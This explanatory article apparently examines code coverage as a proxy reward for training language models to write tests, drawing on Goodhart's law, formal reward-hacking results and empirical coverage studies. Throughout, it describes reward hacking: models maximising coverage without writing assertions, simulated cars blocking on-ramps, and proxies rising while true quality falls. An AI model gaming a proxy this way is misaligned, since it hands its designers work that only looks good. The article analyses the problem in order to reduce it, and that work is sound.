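# Proxy rewards in reinforcement learning: code coverage as a stand-in for test quality

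## What is a proxy reward, and what does code coverage measure?

A proxy reward is a score that designers use to train a system when they cannot measure what they actually want. Proxy rewards are used in reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a system produces an output, a scoring procedure returns a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The system's rule for choosing outputs is called its policy.

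When the system is a language model, the model is the policy. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025), the model reads a prompt x and generates a response y, and training raises the average of a reward r(x, y) minus a penalty for moving too far from a fixed comparison model. The reward can come from human ratings or be computed automatically, for instance by running code that the model has written. Test writing is well suited to automatic scoring because the prompt holds a function, the response is a set of tests for it, and a program can run the tests and compute a score. Researchers already train models this way, as in *Ockhamareto* (2026), which aims for short suites of unit tests (tests that each check one small piece of code).

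The designers of such a system want tests that detect faults, but nobody can measure fault detection directly. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014), in *Coverage and Its Discontents*, point out that the only obvious way to judge a test suite would require a list of every fault in the program, and anyone with that list would not need tests. The difficulty is worst when every test passes, because the results alone don't show whether the program is mostly right or the suite is too weak to reveal its faults. Code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that a suite executes, is easy to measure even then. Ivankovic, Just and Fraser (2019), in *Code coverage at Google*, reported that the company computed it every day for one billion lines of code in seven programming languages.

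Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r* for the true objective and r̃ for the proxy that training uses in its place. They call a reward misspecified when r̃ does not rank outputs in the same order as r*, so that the worse of two outputs can earn the higher score. They caution that a score can be exploited even when a program computes it without human judgement. Such scores are objective but narrow, and under strong optimisation a narrow score can stop reflecting what it was meant to measure, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

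### Tests, oracles and coverage

A test runs part of a program on chosen inputs. Most tests also contain assertions, statements such as "the result equals 180" that make the test fail if they are false. An assertion is one kind of oracle, which is anything that decides whether the program behaved correctly. Groce and colleagues note that oracles vary greatly in difficulty. Detecting a crash is trivial, but the easiest way to check that a file system works properly in every respect is to compare it with another file system that is correct. An adequacy criterion is a rule for judging whether a whole test suite is thorough enough, and most of the familiar ones are based on coverage.

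Statement coverage is the share of a program's executable statements that a test suite runs. Branch coverage, which aviation engineers call decision coverage, is the share of the outcomes at decision points that the suite produces. To cover an "if" fully, the suite must make its condition both true and false at least once each.

Many decisions combine several conditions, and branch coverage can miss errors in them. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA publication, discusses a decision of the form "p or q". One test with only p true and another with both false produce both outcomes, but q is false in both tests, so they would still pass if the programmer had left q out. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes this gap by adding two requirements to decision coverage. Each condition must take both values,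 and the tests must show each condition affecting the outcome independently of the others. For "p or q", three tests are enough: only p true, only q true, and neither true.

In general, a decision with n inputs needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination of inputs would take 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a survey of airborne software that found expressions with 36 inputs. Testing every combination for one of these would take about 69 billion tests, or nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second.

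### What it takes to detect a fault

A test suite detects a fault only if the faulty code runs, the program's internal state becomes wrong, the wrong state affects something observable, such as a return value, and a check (an oracle) catches the error. Testing researchers usually distinguish these four conditions, which Hossain and Dwyer (2022) call execution, infection, propagation and detection in *Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics*. They point out that ordinary coverage measures only execution, and that a suite with no oracles can reach 100%.

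A small function shows how far coverage and detection can part. Under a shop's specification, orders of 100 or more get 10% off. A programmer writes:

```python
def discount(amount):
    if amount > 100:
        return amount * 0.9
    return amount
```

The comparison should be `>=`. The function gives the wrong answer for a single value, 100. Here are three suites that a tester might write for it:

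| Suite | Calls with | Asserts | Statements run | Branches taken | Detects the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 and 200 | nothing | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | no |
| B | 50 and 200 | results are 50 and 180 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | no |
| C | 100 | result is 90 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | yes |

Suite A can detect little besides a crash. Suite B has sound assertions, but `>` and `>=` give the same answer at 50 and at 200, so the faulty comparison runs twice without producing a wrong result. Suite C never reaches the discount line, but its test fails and exposes the bug because the function returns 100 instead of 90. Requiring MC/DC, a stricter coverage criterion, would not help. The decision has only one condition, so suites A and B satisfy MC/DC as well.

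In Wang and colleagues' terms, coverage is a misspecified reward here. Let r* be 1 for a suite that detects the fault and 0 for one that does not, and let r̃ be branch coverage. Then suite C has a true value of 1 and a reward of 0.5, while suites A and B have a true value of 0 and a reward of 1. Training on r̃ would push a model towards suites that miss the fault. It would also give the model no reason to write the assertions in suite B, because suite A earns the same reward without them. Because the function is invented, it can only show that such reversals are possible. Whether higher coverage goes with finding more faults in real programs is an empirical question.

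Real test suites contain such gaps. In *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2019) deleted the entire body of a method, substituted a fixed return value where the method needed one, and reran the tests. In one of their examples, a class stores a set of items and adds one to a version number at each insertion. The test inserts an item and checks the size of the set. It still passes when the code that raises the version number is removed, because no assertion checks the version.

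Across 15 Java projects, the researchers analysed 312 deletions of this kind, all in methods that the tests executed and all undetected. In 63% of the cases, the deletion changed the program's state when the existing tests ran. The inputs were good enough, but the change either never reached the test code or wasn't checked by an assertion there. In the remaining cases, the inputs produced no difference in state, as with suite B and the boundary fault. Because the researchers selected only undetected deletions, the 63% describes why suites miss changes, not how often they do.

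### Mutants and the mutation score

Testers can measure whether a test suite detects faults, as well as which code it executes, by adding faults to the program. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small deliberate change, such as a different constant or a negated condition. The suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it.

Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) gives the example of a loop that counts up by ones and stops when the index equals 10. Changing "equals 10" to "is at least 10" does not change what the program does. The mutation score is the number of mutants the suite kills divided by the number of non-equivalent mutants.

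No algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant, so researchers approximate. Inozemtseva and Holmes treated a mutant as equivalent if the developers' full test suite failed to kill it. This shortcut is common, but they acknowledge that it tends to overcount equivalent mutants. Under this rule, 35% of the mutants of Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, counted as equivalent, compared with 0.4% for the database HSQLDB.

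Changing 0.9 to 0.8 in the discount function gives a mutant that suite B kills, because the call with 200 now returns 160 where the assertion expects 180. Suite A runs the altered line and passes. The mutation score therefore separates two suites that coverage rates as equal. (Suite C has no score on this program, since mutation analysis starts from tests that pass on the original.)

A second mutant, with `>` changed to `>=`, survives suite B, which shows that the suite doesn't test the boundary. This mutant is the correct program. To kill it, a tester has to add a test for an input of 100 and decide what output to expect. The specification requires 90, but a tester or a model that copies the expected output from the existing code will assert 100. The suite then kills both mutants, but the new test will fail if someone fixes the fault.

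Mutation analysis also takes more computation than coverage, because it traditionally requires a run of the test suite for every mutant, while coverage requires only one. Fraser, Ivanković and Just (2021) write in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* that the number of possible mutants long made the method seem intractable and held back its adoption in industry. They report that Google's codebase has two billion lines, with more than 150 million test executions a day.

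Hossain and Dwyer survey a compromise that takes less work, in which a statement counts as covered only if it influences a value that an oracle checks. On the discount function, suite A would score 0% by this measure and suite B would score 100%. The boundary fault would still go undetected, because a check passes whenever the value it tests happens to be right.

### Coverage in practice

Groce and colleagues write that statement and branch coverage are almost the only measures that matter in everyday software development. Many companies require some level of coverage, and researchers who build automated test generators often design them to maximise branch coverage.

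On Google's testing blog, Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020) call 60% coverage "acceptable", 75% "commendable" and 90% "exemplary", though they deny that any one figure suits every product. They favour blocking deployments that fall short of a team's own standard. They also warn that engineers may treat the figure as a box to tick, and may copy and paste tests or add ones of little value to reach it. Because high coverage guarantees only that the tests ran the code, they find coverage reports most useful for showing which code the tests missed. Low coverage guarantees that large areas of the product have no automated tests.

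Aviation has the most demanding rules. DO-178B, guidance on airborne software from the standards body RTCA, assigns software a level based on how serious a failure would be, and that level determines the required coverage. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that developers must show statement coverage at levels A to C, decision coverage at levels A and B, and MC/DC at level A, the most critical. RTCA issued a successor, DO-178C, in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to comply with its rules (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017).

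Engineers who follow this guidance derive tests from the software's requirements rather than writing them to cover code. They check the test results against the requirements, and only then measure coverage. Code that no test has run may indicate a missing test, a requirement that nobody wrote down, or a function that the software should not have. If another test is needed, the engineers derive it from the requirements too.

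Hayhurst and colleagues quote RTCA's explanation for this order of work. People who write tests from the code naturally tend to take its actual output as the expected result. They also cannot discover a requirement the programmer never implemented, because the missing code has no lines to cover.

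## Why can maximising a correlated measure lower what it stands for?

Training a model to raise coverage might not give better tests, even if, among the test suites programmers ordinarily write, those with higher coverage tend to detect more faults. That correlation reflects the suites people already write, so a kind of suite that almost nobody writes hardly affects it. Training pushes the model towards whatever scores highest, which may be that kind of suite.

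*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common, with a probability of 0.49 each, and have true values of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 0.02 and a true value of 0.4. The proxy mixes true value with an irrelevant feature and scores the outputs at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, in that order. Over the system's ordinary behaviour, proxy and true value correlate strongly, at about 0.88. But the rare output has the highest proxy score, so a system that maximises the proxy always produces it. The average true value then drops from 0.74 to 0.4.

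Goodhart's law is the general form of this warning. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in the 1970s, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither version can be used to predict when a regularity will collapse or how badly.

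Imperfect correlation alone does not make the true reward fall when the proxy is maximised. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) work through the case where the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Selecting for high proxy scores partly selects for high noise, so the true reward is lower than the score suggests. But each extra point of proxy still adds, on average, a fixed fraction of a point of true reward, equal to the square of the correlation. With a correlation of 0.37, each extra point would add about 0.14 points of true reward, however high the score went.

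The true reward can fall only if its relationship to the proxy changes as proxy scores rise. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the data used to train a scoring model, the model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, even well past the point where length helps. A proxy's accuracy therefore matters most among its highest-scoring outputs. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares proxies that rank the best responses in reverse with proxies that rank the worst ones in reverse. Errors among the best responses can look harmless under light optimisation, but quality collapses as optimisation continues. A proxy that ranks good outputs correctly can guide training well enough even if it misranks bad ones.

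### The geometry of a rise and a fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why true reward often rises and then falls. The paper uses a finite Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. An agent is in one of a limited number of states, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state with some probability. Later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

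The explanation starts by describing each policy by how often it does things. For every pair of a state and an action, one adds up how often the policy takes that action in that state, giving later steps less weight. The resulting list of frequencies, η, is the policy's occupancy measure. If R is the list of rewards for the same pairs, the policy's expected total reward is

J(π) = η · R,

that is, each frequency times its reward, summed. The frequencies that policies can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and with deterministic policies at its corners. A reward function is a direction in this space. Training on it means moving through the solid to the point that lies furthest in that direction.

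Karwowski and colleagues measure how much the proxy differs from the true reward by the angle between the two, ignoring differences that no policy can affect. When the angle is zero, both rewards rank all policies identically.

Suppose an optimiser starts from a policy inside the solid and follows the steepest increase in the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true reward also rises at first. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid, where the frequency of some action has dropped to zero and can't go lower. The optimiser then has to move along the face, in whatever direction still increases the proxy. This new direction may make an angle of more than 90° with the true reward, in which case the true reward starts to fall while the proxy keeps rising.

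The path bends again at each new face. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance shrinks along the way, which means that the path points further and further from the proxy's direction. The true reward therefore becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues, though it may keep rising along every face that the path crosses.

To see how often the fall occurs, the researchers generated small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random transition tables with up to 512 states. In each, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They optimised each proxy with increasing strength. The true reward ended below its peak in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure includes drops of any size and depends on how the researchers sampled their environments, so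 it can't be used to estimate how often rewarding coverage would lower test quality. But the effect does occur in random problems that weren't designed to produce it.

The same geometry gives a rule for stopping early. Suppose the designers believe that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, but don't know in which direction. If the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy, the true reward could be at an angle of up to φ + θ to the step. In that worst case, the step lowers the true reward if φ + θ is more than 90°. Training should therefore stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy vector. For θ = 30°, that threshold is half the rate at which the proxy would rise with no faces in the way.

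Up to that point, no true reward within the angle can fall. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that, if the gains shrink steadily, the policy at this stopping point has the best worst-case true reward of any policy along the path. In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward.

However, the rule can sacrifice a lot of reward, because it stops training as soon as any one of the possible true rewards would start to fall, even if nearly all the others would still be rising. The average loss was between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment, and was smaller when the angle θ was small. If the designers underestimate the angle, the guarantee disappears, and in the worst case the result is as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from an expensive but direct evaluation, such as expert judgement. For coverage,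 that would require measuring fault detection on at least a sample of test suites, using programs with known faults.

### Reaching code and checking results

The same rise and fall occurs in a small model of test writing. A test writer has one unit of effort and puts x of it into reaching code and y into checking results, so x + y is at most 1. Coverage is x. Detection is x times y, because a test catches a fault only if it runs the faulty code and checks what the code produced.

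If writers choose uniformly at random from the strategies the budget allows, coverage and detection have a correlation of about 0.37. Average detection among strategies with coverage x is x(1 − x)/2, which rises until x = 0.5 and then falls. The correlation is positive overall because three quarters of the strategies have coverage below 0.5, where average detection rises with coverage.

Detection peaks at 0.25, when x = y = 0.5. Maximising coverage means x = 1, which leaves nothing for checking, so detection is zero. Choosing at random would give a higher average detection, 0.083. The noisy proxy described earlier had the same correlation of 0.37, but increasing it always helped, so a designer can't tell from the correlation alone which kind of proxy they have.

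Partial optimisation falls in between. Suppose someone draws n strategies at random and keeps the one with the highest coverage:

| Strategies drawn | Average coverage of the one kept | Average detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.104 |
| 14 | 0.77 | 0.082 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.039 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.014 |

Selecting among three strategies improves on chance, but selecting among 14 is already slightly worse than not selecting at all, even though coverage has more than doubled.

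The budget corresponds to the polytope's faces. A writer starting at x = y = 0.25 has half the budget left. Putting that half into coverage raises x to 0.75 and triples detection, from 0.06 to 0.19. After that, the writer can increase coverage only by taking effort away from checking, and detection falls to zero.

The result depends on coverage and checking sharing a limited budget. If x and y could each reach 1 independently, raising coverage would never reduce checking, and detection would rise with coverage for any writer who did some checking. The result also depends on the proxy omitting checking, though adding it to the score is not always enough, because a score of 0.6x + 0.4y is still highest at x = 1. Finally, the result depends on multiplying x and y to get detection. If detection were 0.7x + 0.3y, full coverage would be the best strategy and detection would not fall.

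There would also be no fall if something outside the budget did the checking, such as a crash detector, or if a rule kept y fixed. With y held at 0.25, the highest possible coverage is 0.75, and detection there is 0.19. (Paying only for suites that pass a validity gate is another way to change the incentives.)

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove more general versions of these results. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, the proxy includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value.

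That does not necessarily make the person worse off overall. The proof that optimisation eventually does serious harm requires two further conditions. First, any sufficiently large change to the world must be impossible or undesirable, as tends to happen when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the harm disappears if the system cannot alter the omitted attributes, and that a person who keeps revising the proxy can get steady improvements, provided the system wastes no resources and doesn't move too fast between revisions.

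A more recent paper, Wang and Huang's *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), applies this reasoning to AI systems trained against any evaluation that misses some aspects of quality. It proves that such a system will put too little effort into those aspects, and it calls reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". The theorem is weaker than this sounds, because it compares the system only with the best possible use of the same effort and doesn't show that training lowers quality. A system could fall well short of that ideal and still be far better than it was before training.

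Rewarding coverage also treats a means as an end, since running code is only a step towards finding faults in it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which even a small reward for an intermediate stage makes staying there the highest-scoring policy. The agent never moves on to the goal, even though the reward for reaching it is much larger.

### Two definitions of a hackable proxy

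Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Write J̃ for a policy's expected proxy reward and J* for its expected true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

J̃(π) < J̃(π′) and J*(π) > J*(π′).

In other words, some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. In the discount example, moving from suite C to suite B does this.

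It isn't always obvious whether simplifying a reward is safe under this definition. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

These safe simplifications disappear once policies can act at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that if neither reward is constant across all policies, the pair is unhackable only when both rewards rank every policy in the same order. The proof is short if a policy may pick between other policies at random at the start and then follow its pick throughout. We can then mix a policy that is best under both rewards with one that is worst under both, in any proportion. Any other policy π matches one of these mixtures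 on true reward and one on proxy reward. If those two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats π on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the pair is hackable. If the pair is unhackable, each policy must therefore match the same mixture on both rewards, so the two rankings are identical.

Hardly any practical proxy meets this standard, and coverage certainly doesn't. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict. It counts policies that training might never reach, and a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. The definition is therefore little help in choosing between two imperfect proxies.

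*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a less demanding test based on a reference policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. The paper requires a proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The proxy is hackable if maximising it can give less true reward than the reference policy does.

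One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. When people drive normally, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes. But the self-driving cars maximise average speed by blocking the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely. The reach-and-check model is also hackable in this sense, with random choice as the reference policy.

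Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the change in true reward:

(J*(π) − J*(ref)) / σ* ≥ (1/r) × [ (J̃(π) − J̃(ref)) / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ].

Here σ* and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy. χ² (chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure has moved from the reference policy's, and it grows very large when the new policy often does things the reference policy rarely did. If the gain in proxy reward exceeds the penalty for moving away, the true reward must have improved. The remedy is therefore to maximise the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ = σ̃√(1 − r²), so the penalty is larger when the correlation is weaker.

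In the reach-and-check model, for example, drawing strategies with probability proportional to their coverage, instead of uniformly, raises average coverage from 0.33 to 0.5. The bound guarantees that average detection rises by at least 0.009, and it actually rises by 0.017.

Training of language models already uses a similar penalty, based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that KL divergence is too lenient towards behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows. They also recommend penalising changes in the occupancy measure instead of changes in individual actions, because a slightly different choice of action can lead, over many steps, to very different states. (For a language model that writes a single response, the two amount to the same thing.) The table gives the true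 reward in their four realistic tests, where higher is better:

| Test | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
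| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Optimising the proxy lowered true reward in every test without a penalty and raised it in every test with the χ² penalty. The evidence for preferring χ² to KL is strong for insulin dosing but weak for the language model, where the difference between them is smaller than the variation between KL runs. The results also somewhat overstate how well all the penalties work, because the researchers report the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward. A designer who can't measure true reward would have to guess the strength.

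### Over-optimised reward models

The best-known measurements of the rise and fall come from a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues on reward models, which are models trained to predict human preferences. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model's judgements in their place. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling (generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score).

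As optimisation continued, the true score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, Gao and colleagues fitted the true score with

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Under the best-of-n formula, the true score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data both reduced the fall in true score. Adding a KL penalty only stopped training sooner and did not improve the true score at a given distance, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

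*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They treat optimisation as choosing the best of many responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons in the data, and p the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

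σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nobody can do better than picking the best relevant one. Moving further from the starting model than the data can support therefore has no benefit and risks over-optimisation.

In experiments where a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the true reward and the number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000, the peak true reward closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on log M fitted about equally well. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases the square root of log M by only about 40%. The result also concerns proxies that are wrong because they have seen too little data, whereas coverage doesn't measure whether tests check the code's results, and more data won't change that.

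*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) takes the selection argument to its extreme, giving conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy does far worse than a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the true reward. A proxy good enough to avoid this would require an impractical amount of information about what the designers want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids this outcome and produces useful results, much as choosing among three strategies beats choosing among 14 in the table above.

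Other work examines when a KL penalty is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the proxy as the true value plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward under a KL penalty while its true value hardly improves. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, optimisation under the penalty works, and the true value can grow without limit. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that penalties based on Rényi divergence instead can rule out these arbitrarily high proxy rewards. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so enormous errors are impossible. But its error isn't independent of the true value, because raising coverage can take effort away from checking, so the result for light-tailed, independent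 errors doesn't apply.

Sometimes the true reward does not rise even at first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of language models trained on legal reasoning, the proxy rewarded surface features of the answers. Over about 15,000 scored responses, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, and every surface feature changed as intended. But the true reward stayed close to zero, averaging 0.03 over the second half of training.

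## Does higher coverage go with finding more faults?

Coverage can be a useful proxy only if ordinary test suites that cover more code also tend to find more faults. Researchers have measured this since the 1990s without reaching agreement. Inozemtseva and Holmes reviewed twelve other studies in 2014. Eight of them found that at least one type of coverage was correlated with better fault detection, even among suites of the same size. But the strength of the link varied between studies, and most found that it wasn't linear. Most of the programs they tested were very small.

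Two papers at the same conference that year used much more code and came to opposite conclusions. Both studied ordinary suites, meaning ones that developers had written, random selections from those, or the output of a tool that doesn't aim for coverage. (Suites that a tool generates to reach a coverage target raise separate questions.)

### Random suites from five programs

Inozemtseva and Holmes took the developers' full test suites for five Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines. From each full suite they drew 1,000 random suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, up to 3,000 tests where the program had that many. They measured how much code each of the resulting 31,000 suites covered and how many mutants it killed.

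They scored effectiveness in two ways. Raw effectiveness is the mutation score for the whole program. Normalised effectiveness counts only the mutants in code that the suite runs, so it reflects how thoroughly the suite checks what it reaches. Suppose mutants are spread evenly through a program. A suite that covers half the code and kills 80% of the mutants there has a raw effectiveness of 40%. Another suite that covers 60% and kills 70% of the mutants there has a raw effectiveness of 42%, so it scores higher on the raw measure but lower on the normalised one. In the reach-and-check model described earlier, raw effectiveness corresponds to x times y and normalised effectiveness to y alone.

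To compare these scores with coverage, the researchers used Kendall's τ, a correlation that depends only on rankings. Pick two suites at random. Then τ is the probability that the suite with higher coverage is also the more effective one, minus the probability that it is the less effective one. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.8 means that coverage identifies the better suite 90% of the time, and a τ of zero means that it does no better than a coin toss. The table gives the results for statement coverage with suites of all sizes mixed together:

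| Program | Tests in the full suite | τ with raw effectiveness | τ with normalised effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 1,415 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure Compiler | 7,947 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 628 | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 1,764 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 3,857 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Across all the coverage types measured, τ ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 for raw effectiveness and from −0.35 to 0.84 for normalised effectiveness.

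The raw correlations arise partly because a suite that covers more code runs more mutants and so has more chances to kill them. The normalised measure removes this advantage, and the correlation is lower in every program. In HSQLDB the normalised correlation is negative because the suites with higher coverage contained tests that ran a lot of code but killed few of the mutants in it.

Suites with higher coverage also tend to contain more tests, and the number of tests also correlated with effectiveness. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore compared suites of the same size, and the correlation between coverage and effectiveness always fell. For Joda Time, it fell from 0.80–0.85 to about zero. The correlation for Closure Compiler fell in the same way when effectiveness was normalised. At the other extreme, Apache POI's correlation between coverage and raw effectiveness stayed between 0.46 and 0.85.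 With size fixed, coverage generally correlated moderately with raw effectiveness and weakly with normalised effectiveness.

The researchers concluded that low coverage is a useful warning but that a fixed coverage target is unlikely to produce an effective suite. They also found that stricter types of coverage were no more informative than statement coverage, and they questioned whether the aviation rule requiring MC/DC improves quality enough to justify its cost. Their evidence gives weak support for that doubt, because they measured a related criterion instead of MC/DC itself and their random suites differ greatly from the tests that engineers derive from requirements.

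Few of the 31,000 suites had very high coverage. HSQLDB's full suite reaches only 27% of the program's statements, so no suite drawn from it could cover more. Some older studies had found that coverage starts to matter only near the top of the range, and this experiment could have missed such an effect. Inozemtseva and Holmes reply that a benefit that appears only above 90% coverage would be of little use to most developers. Such a benefit could matter more for a model in training, which can keep raising coverage long after a developer would have stopped.

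### One suite from each of hundreds of projects

A developer usually has a single test suite and wants to know whether it is good enough. In the other 2014 paper, *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce therefore compared projects with one another instead of comparing many suites for the same project. They collected Java projects from GitHub and discarded those that wouldn't build, failed their own tests or took over an hour to analyse. They obtained mutation scores for about 250 projects and could match these with statement coverage for 232. They then ran the same analysis on suites from Randoop, a tool that generates tests largely at random.

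For the developers' suites, the mutation score was on average 0.87 times the statement coverage. The fit had an R² of 0.94, where 1 would mean coverage predicts the mutation score perfectly. For Randoop's suites, R² was 0.72. Statement coverage predicted mutation scores better than branch or path coverage did. Adding project size, suite size and code complexity to a model that already included statement coverage barely improved its predictions.

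These R² values probably overstate how closely coverage tracks fault finding. The researchers forced the fitted line through zero, since a suite that covers nothing can't kill any mutants. For such a fit, R² normally compares the line with predicting zero for every project, which is easier to beat than predicting the average. Kendall's τ, which avoids this problem, was still high for the developers' suites, at 0.82, and was 0.54 for Randoop's.

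The link was also weaker among well-tested projects. For the 41 developer-written suites with at least 80% statement coverage, τ was only 0.46, although R² stayed at 0.95. Coverage was therefore much better at separating poorly tested projects from well-tested ones than at ranking the well-tested ones. Gopinath and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on random testing with a similar pattern. Branch coverage correlated closely with fault detection while coverage was rising fast, but the correlation became very weak once coverage levelled off and the tests kept finding faults.

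The way mutation tools work may partly explain the ranking of the coverage types. The number of mutants in a project rises almost in proportion to its number of statements, so longer blocks of code contribute more mutants. Statement coverage also gives longer blocks more weight, whereas branch coverage counts both outcomes of a decision equally. If a suite killed every mutant it reached, and each statement had the same number of mutants, its mutation score would equal its statement coverage. The slope of 0.87 suggests that developers' suites come fairly close to this, because developers usually check most of what they run. A reward for coverage alone does not encourage that checking.

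The two papers from 2014 can both be right because they made different comparisons. Across projects, coverage varies from almost nothing to almost everything, and suites that run very little of the code are bound to be weak. Within one project, among suites with the same number of tests, the differences are smaller and depend more on what the tests check. The second comparison is closer to training, where a model can't choose which function to test and so learns only from differences between suites for the same function.

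### Do mutants stand for real faults?

Both papers counted killed mutants because real faults are hard to collect in large numbers. Their results are evidence about fault detection only if mutants resemble the mistakes programmers make, and two papers on that question also seem to contradict each other.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, went through the histories of five Java programs and isolated 357 faults that developers had found and fixed. For each fault, they assembled one or more pairs of test suites that differed only in one test, which the developers had added or strengthened to expose the fault. If mutants behave like real faults, that test should also kill some mutants that the rest of the suite missed.

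This happened for 73% of the faults. For another 10%, the researchers thought that better mutation tools could have produced a suitable mutant, for instance by swapping two arguments in a call. The remaining 17% had no obvious counterpart among mutants. Most of these faults came from a wrong or incomplete algorithm, which a small edit to correct code would not imitate.

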